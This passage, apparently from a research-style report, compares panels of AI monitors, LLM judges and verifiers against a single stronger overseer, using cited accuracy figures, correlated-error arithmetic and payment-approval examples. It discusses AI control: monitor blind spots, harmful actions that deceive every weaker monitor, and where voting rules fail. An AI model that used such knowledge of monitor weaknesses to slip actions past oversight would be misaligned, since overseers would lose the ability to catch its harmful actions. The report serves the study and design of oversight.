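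Five monitors use five times the compute of one. Five monitoring systems the size of OpenAI's would together use about as much compute as the work they monitor. A fair comparison should therefore give the single monitor the same total compute, which might allow a larger model or more time to examine each action.

A stronger monitor could catch some of the actions that deceive all five weaker ones, which more monitors of the same kind can't do. In the normal model, a monitor without the 5% blind spot would match the ensemble at a false-alarm rate of 4.9% even if it missed 16.5% of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only slightly better than the 20% each member misses. But a developer can't assume that a stronger monitor has no blind spot.

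### Panels of language-model judges

Much of the evidence on this comparison comes from panels of language models that judge answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The table gives agreement with human judgements on three sets of questions, corrected for chance.

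| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. But this was mostly because the small models were better judges of these answers than GPT-4, and pooling their verdicts added little. GPT-4's score on Natural Questions also rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink. In a separate test of ranking chatbots, the panel did beat its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.778 against 0.730.

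*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on four tests. Three cover inference between sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and count as correct the answer that most of 100 human annotators chose. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges pick the better of two responses.

| Test, 1,000 items each | Best single judge | Majority vote of nine |
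|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The judges' errors were so correlated on every test that the nine were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. If they had erred independently, the vote on MNLI would have been right about 94% of the time. Removing any one of six judges improved the vote on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

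Panels look better when compared with the average judge instead of the best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their vote scored 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 above the best judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also reports that a majority vote across models agrees with human coders better than the average model does, but this does not show whether the vote beats the best model.

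Developers often don't know which judge is best, and the best one can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but a developer who chose it for that reason would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, lower than the panel of all nine judges. The best judge in Kohli's table was also identified from the results themselves, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

If a developer asked a person to decide whenever the judges disagreed, the person would have to decide 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items in Kohli's data, because all nine judges agreed on only 319. The judges were wrong on 29 of those 319, about one in eleven, and nobody would check them. Some of these items are ambiguous, and for those the annotators' majority answer may be more a preference than a fact.

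Adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three inference tests with 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The 32 judges also matched the spread of the 100 annotators' answers only about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would, and the estimated limit for unlimited similar judges was hardly higher.

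Choosing members for variety did somewhat better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, although the new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy and those they replaced ranked between first and sixth. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the gain may not carry over to new items.

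In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. When the judges debated, every arrangement scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), by contrast, a panel of 21 judges labelling shopping data outperformed every individual judge. Some of the judges were the same model with different prompts, and the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

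Two effective votes can therefore be enough or not, depending on how much better the best member is than the rest. For scores whose errors average to zero, the condition is exact. With the effective number that Afrin and Shihab define for unequal members, the mean is more accurate than the best member when

best member's error variance > average error variance / effective number

When an ensemble of reward models has an effective number of 2, a single model beats the ensemble's mean if its error variance is less than half the members' average. The result of a vote is harder to predict, because the majority can be wrong on every item that most judges find hard. On MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so none was twice as good as the average, but the vote still hardly improved on the best judge.

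### Stricter panels

Most of these panels take a vote. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) instead tested the any-flag rule, under which a committee accepts a query only if every judge calls it correct. Six language models wrote the 492 database queries and also judged them, in committees of every size. The researchers checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases.

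The study scored each committee by the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones it accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did only slightly better. Committees of four or five let through few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. The arithmetic predicts this pattern. The judges answered yes or no, so the study couldn't compare a committee with one judge set to be equally strict. Five of the six models solved nearly all the tasks, so the figures for wrong queries probably rest on few cases.

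A panel can also become more accurate by deciding fewer cases. In *VStress* (2026), seven verifiers with weakly related errors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.807, compared with 0.719 for a single call to one verifier. (Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong candidates equal weight.) But the seven decided only 55% of cases, while the single call decided 98%. A fair comparison would let the single verifier decline the 45% of cases it is least sure about.

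### Having the right answer and finding it

Coverage and selection limit what any ensemble can achieve. Coverage is the share of cases on which at least one member is right, and selection is the step of finding that member's answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats them as separate resources, because drawing more candidates makes a good one more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

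At least one of the nine judges in Kohli's panel was right on 94.9% of MNLI items (all nine were wrong on only 51), while the panel's vote was right on 72.0%. But nine random guesses among the three labels would include a correct one 97.4% of the time, so the 94.9% is not evidence that the judges had useful knowledge.

Coverage is more informative when a problem has many possible answers. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of three language models. It measured coverage and selection separately, although the models were solving problems together rather than acting as overseers. The average results on five sets of mathematics and physics problems were as follows.

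| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Strongest member | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with about the team's compute | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Trained team | 66.7% |

The strongest member gained almost ten points from extra compute alone, so it matters that comparisons use equal compute. The team, which had learned ways of working together from 15 practice problems, did better still. It even beat the score from always choosing the best of the members' separate answers, because members corrected and completed one another's reasoning and reached some answers that none had found alone. A rule that only combines finished verdicts can't produce such answers, although *SLMJury* suggests that discussion doesn't automatically help judges.

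A second team, working on questions of knowledge and logic, produced at least one correct candidate answer for 87.9% of the questions but chose a correct one for only 72.8%. Across eight sets of problems, Pappu and colleagues found that teams improved most on their strongest member where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect. The relationship was strong, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although eight sets is a small sample.

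Selection can fail badly even with a fairly accurate verifier. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model wrote 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem.

| How the final answer is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.9% |
| Majority vote among the solutions | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
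| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |

Reversing one verdict in ten cost 24 points. The reason is that wrong solutions often outnumber right ones, so a small share of the wrong ones can still make up much of what the verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the limit. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns a solution that the verifier accepts, its success rate can't exceed

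τp / (τp + (1 − p)f)

however many solutions it draws. On a hard problem where 5% of solutions are right, a verifier that is right 90% of the time gives a limit of only 32%.

Requiring a solution to pass several verifiers could raise this limit. If three such verifiers make independent errors, together they accept 73% of right solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones, and the limit rises to 97%. But if half of each verifier's wrong acceptances are shared by all three, together they still accept about 5% of wrong solutions, and the limit is only 43%.

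### The case for one stronger overseer

These results suggest spending at least part of the budget on improving one overseer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) shows judges two chatbot responses that contain advertising and tests whether they can predict which one people prefer, or whether people consider them equal. In its two held-out comparisons, a vote of eight judges scored 47.87% and 50.43%, while the best single judge scored 48.14% and 50.32%, so voting brought essentially no improvement. A much smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 50.54% and 55.76% after training on human preferences. The training gave it information about what people like, which adding another similar judge to the vote wouldn't provide.

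Extra verifiers can add nothing. In three of the four settings in *RouteAudit* (2026), one verifier led to final answers of exactly the same quality as the full set of two or three. The verifiers inspected the same solutions, two of them used the same underlying model, and some pairs had error correlations of nearly 0.9.

A developer with enough labelled data to identify the best overseer can also use those data to improve an ensemble. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that keeping only the best verifiers improved on a plain average by a mean of 3.6%, and learning a weight for each improved on it by 7.8%. Kohli found that weighting judges by their accuracy improved the vote on MNLI by only 0.2 points. Weights probably help most when some members are much worse than others, and they can't help on a case that every member gets wrong.

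Research on AI control, which studies how to use capable models that may be untrustworthy, has produced similar results. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) reports that Koran and colleagues (2026) found that ensembles of diverse monitors usually did better than a single stronger monitor of about the same cost. In a later experiment, Jha found that the monitors' skill mattered more than their diversity, and that the gain from combining them shrank as they improved.

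Relying on a single overseer is still risky, because nothing else checks its errors and a developer may learn too late that it was a poor choice for a new kind of case. With a limited budget, it is reasonable to improve the best overseer first, then add another only if tests at equal cost show that it catches things the first one misses.

### Members that see different evidence

Different models may still make the same mistake if they all work from the same information. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked from one specification, and judges that read the same document likewise depend on it being right. Suppose a company's monitors check each payment against the supplier's invoice, and the invoice is wrong in 2% of cases. In those cases, even monitors that read the invoice perfectly will approve the wrong payment, and adding more of them won't help. If other monitors check a separate purchase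 record that is also wrong 2% of the time, and its errors are independent of the invoice's, both documents will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases.

Comparing the evidence that monitors use is a more practical way for a developer to seek independence than comparing model families. A developer can often find out where a record came from and who can change it, but can't easily tell which mistakes two language models share. A monitor with access to different evidence may be worth adding even if it runs on the same model as the others.

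Separate evidence also allows a less restrictive rule. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a rule that counted independent sources of evidence was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but it wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

Such a rule blocks so little because a single false alarm can't stop a payment. Suppose three different monitors read each of three records, and a payment goes through if, for at least two of the records, at least one monitor approves it. One monitor's mistaken flag then has no effect. Under the any-flag rule, where one flag is enough to block a payment, nine monitors that each wrongly flagged 1% of good payments would block 8.6% of them if their errors were independent.

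Counting sources requires reliable monitors, however. If every record is accurate but each monitor independently misses 20% of bad payments, then for 48% of bad payments, at least two records will each have a monitor that approves the payment. The any-flag rule would stop nearly all of those payments. Counting sources suits a system whose main risk is a bad record, while the any-flag rule is safer when the main risk is that a monitor misreads an accurate record.
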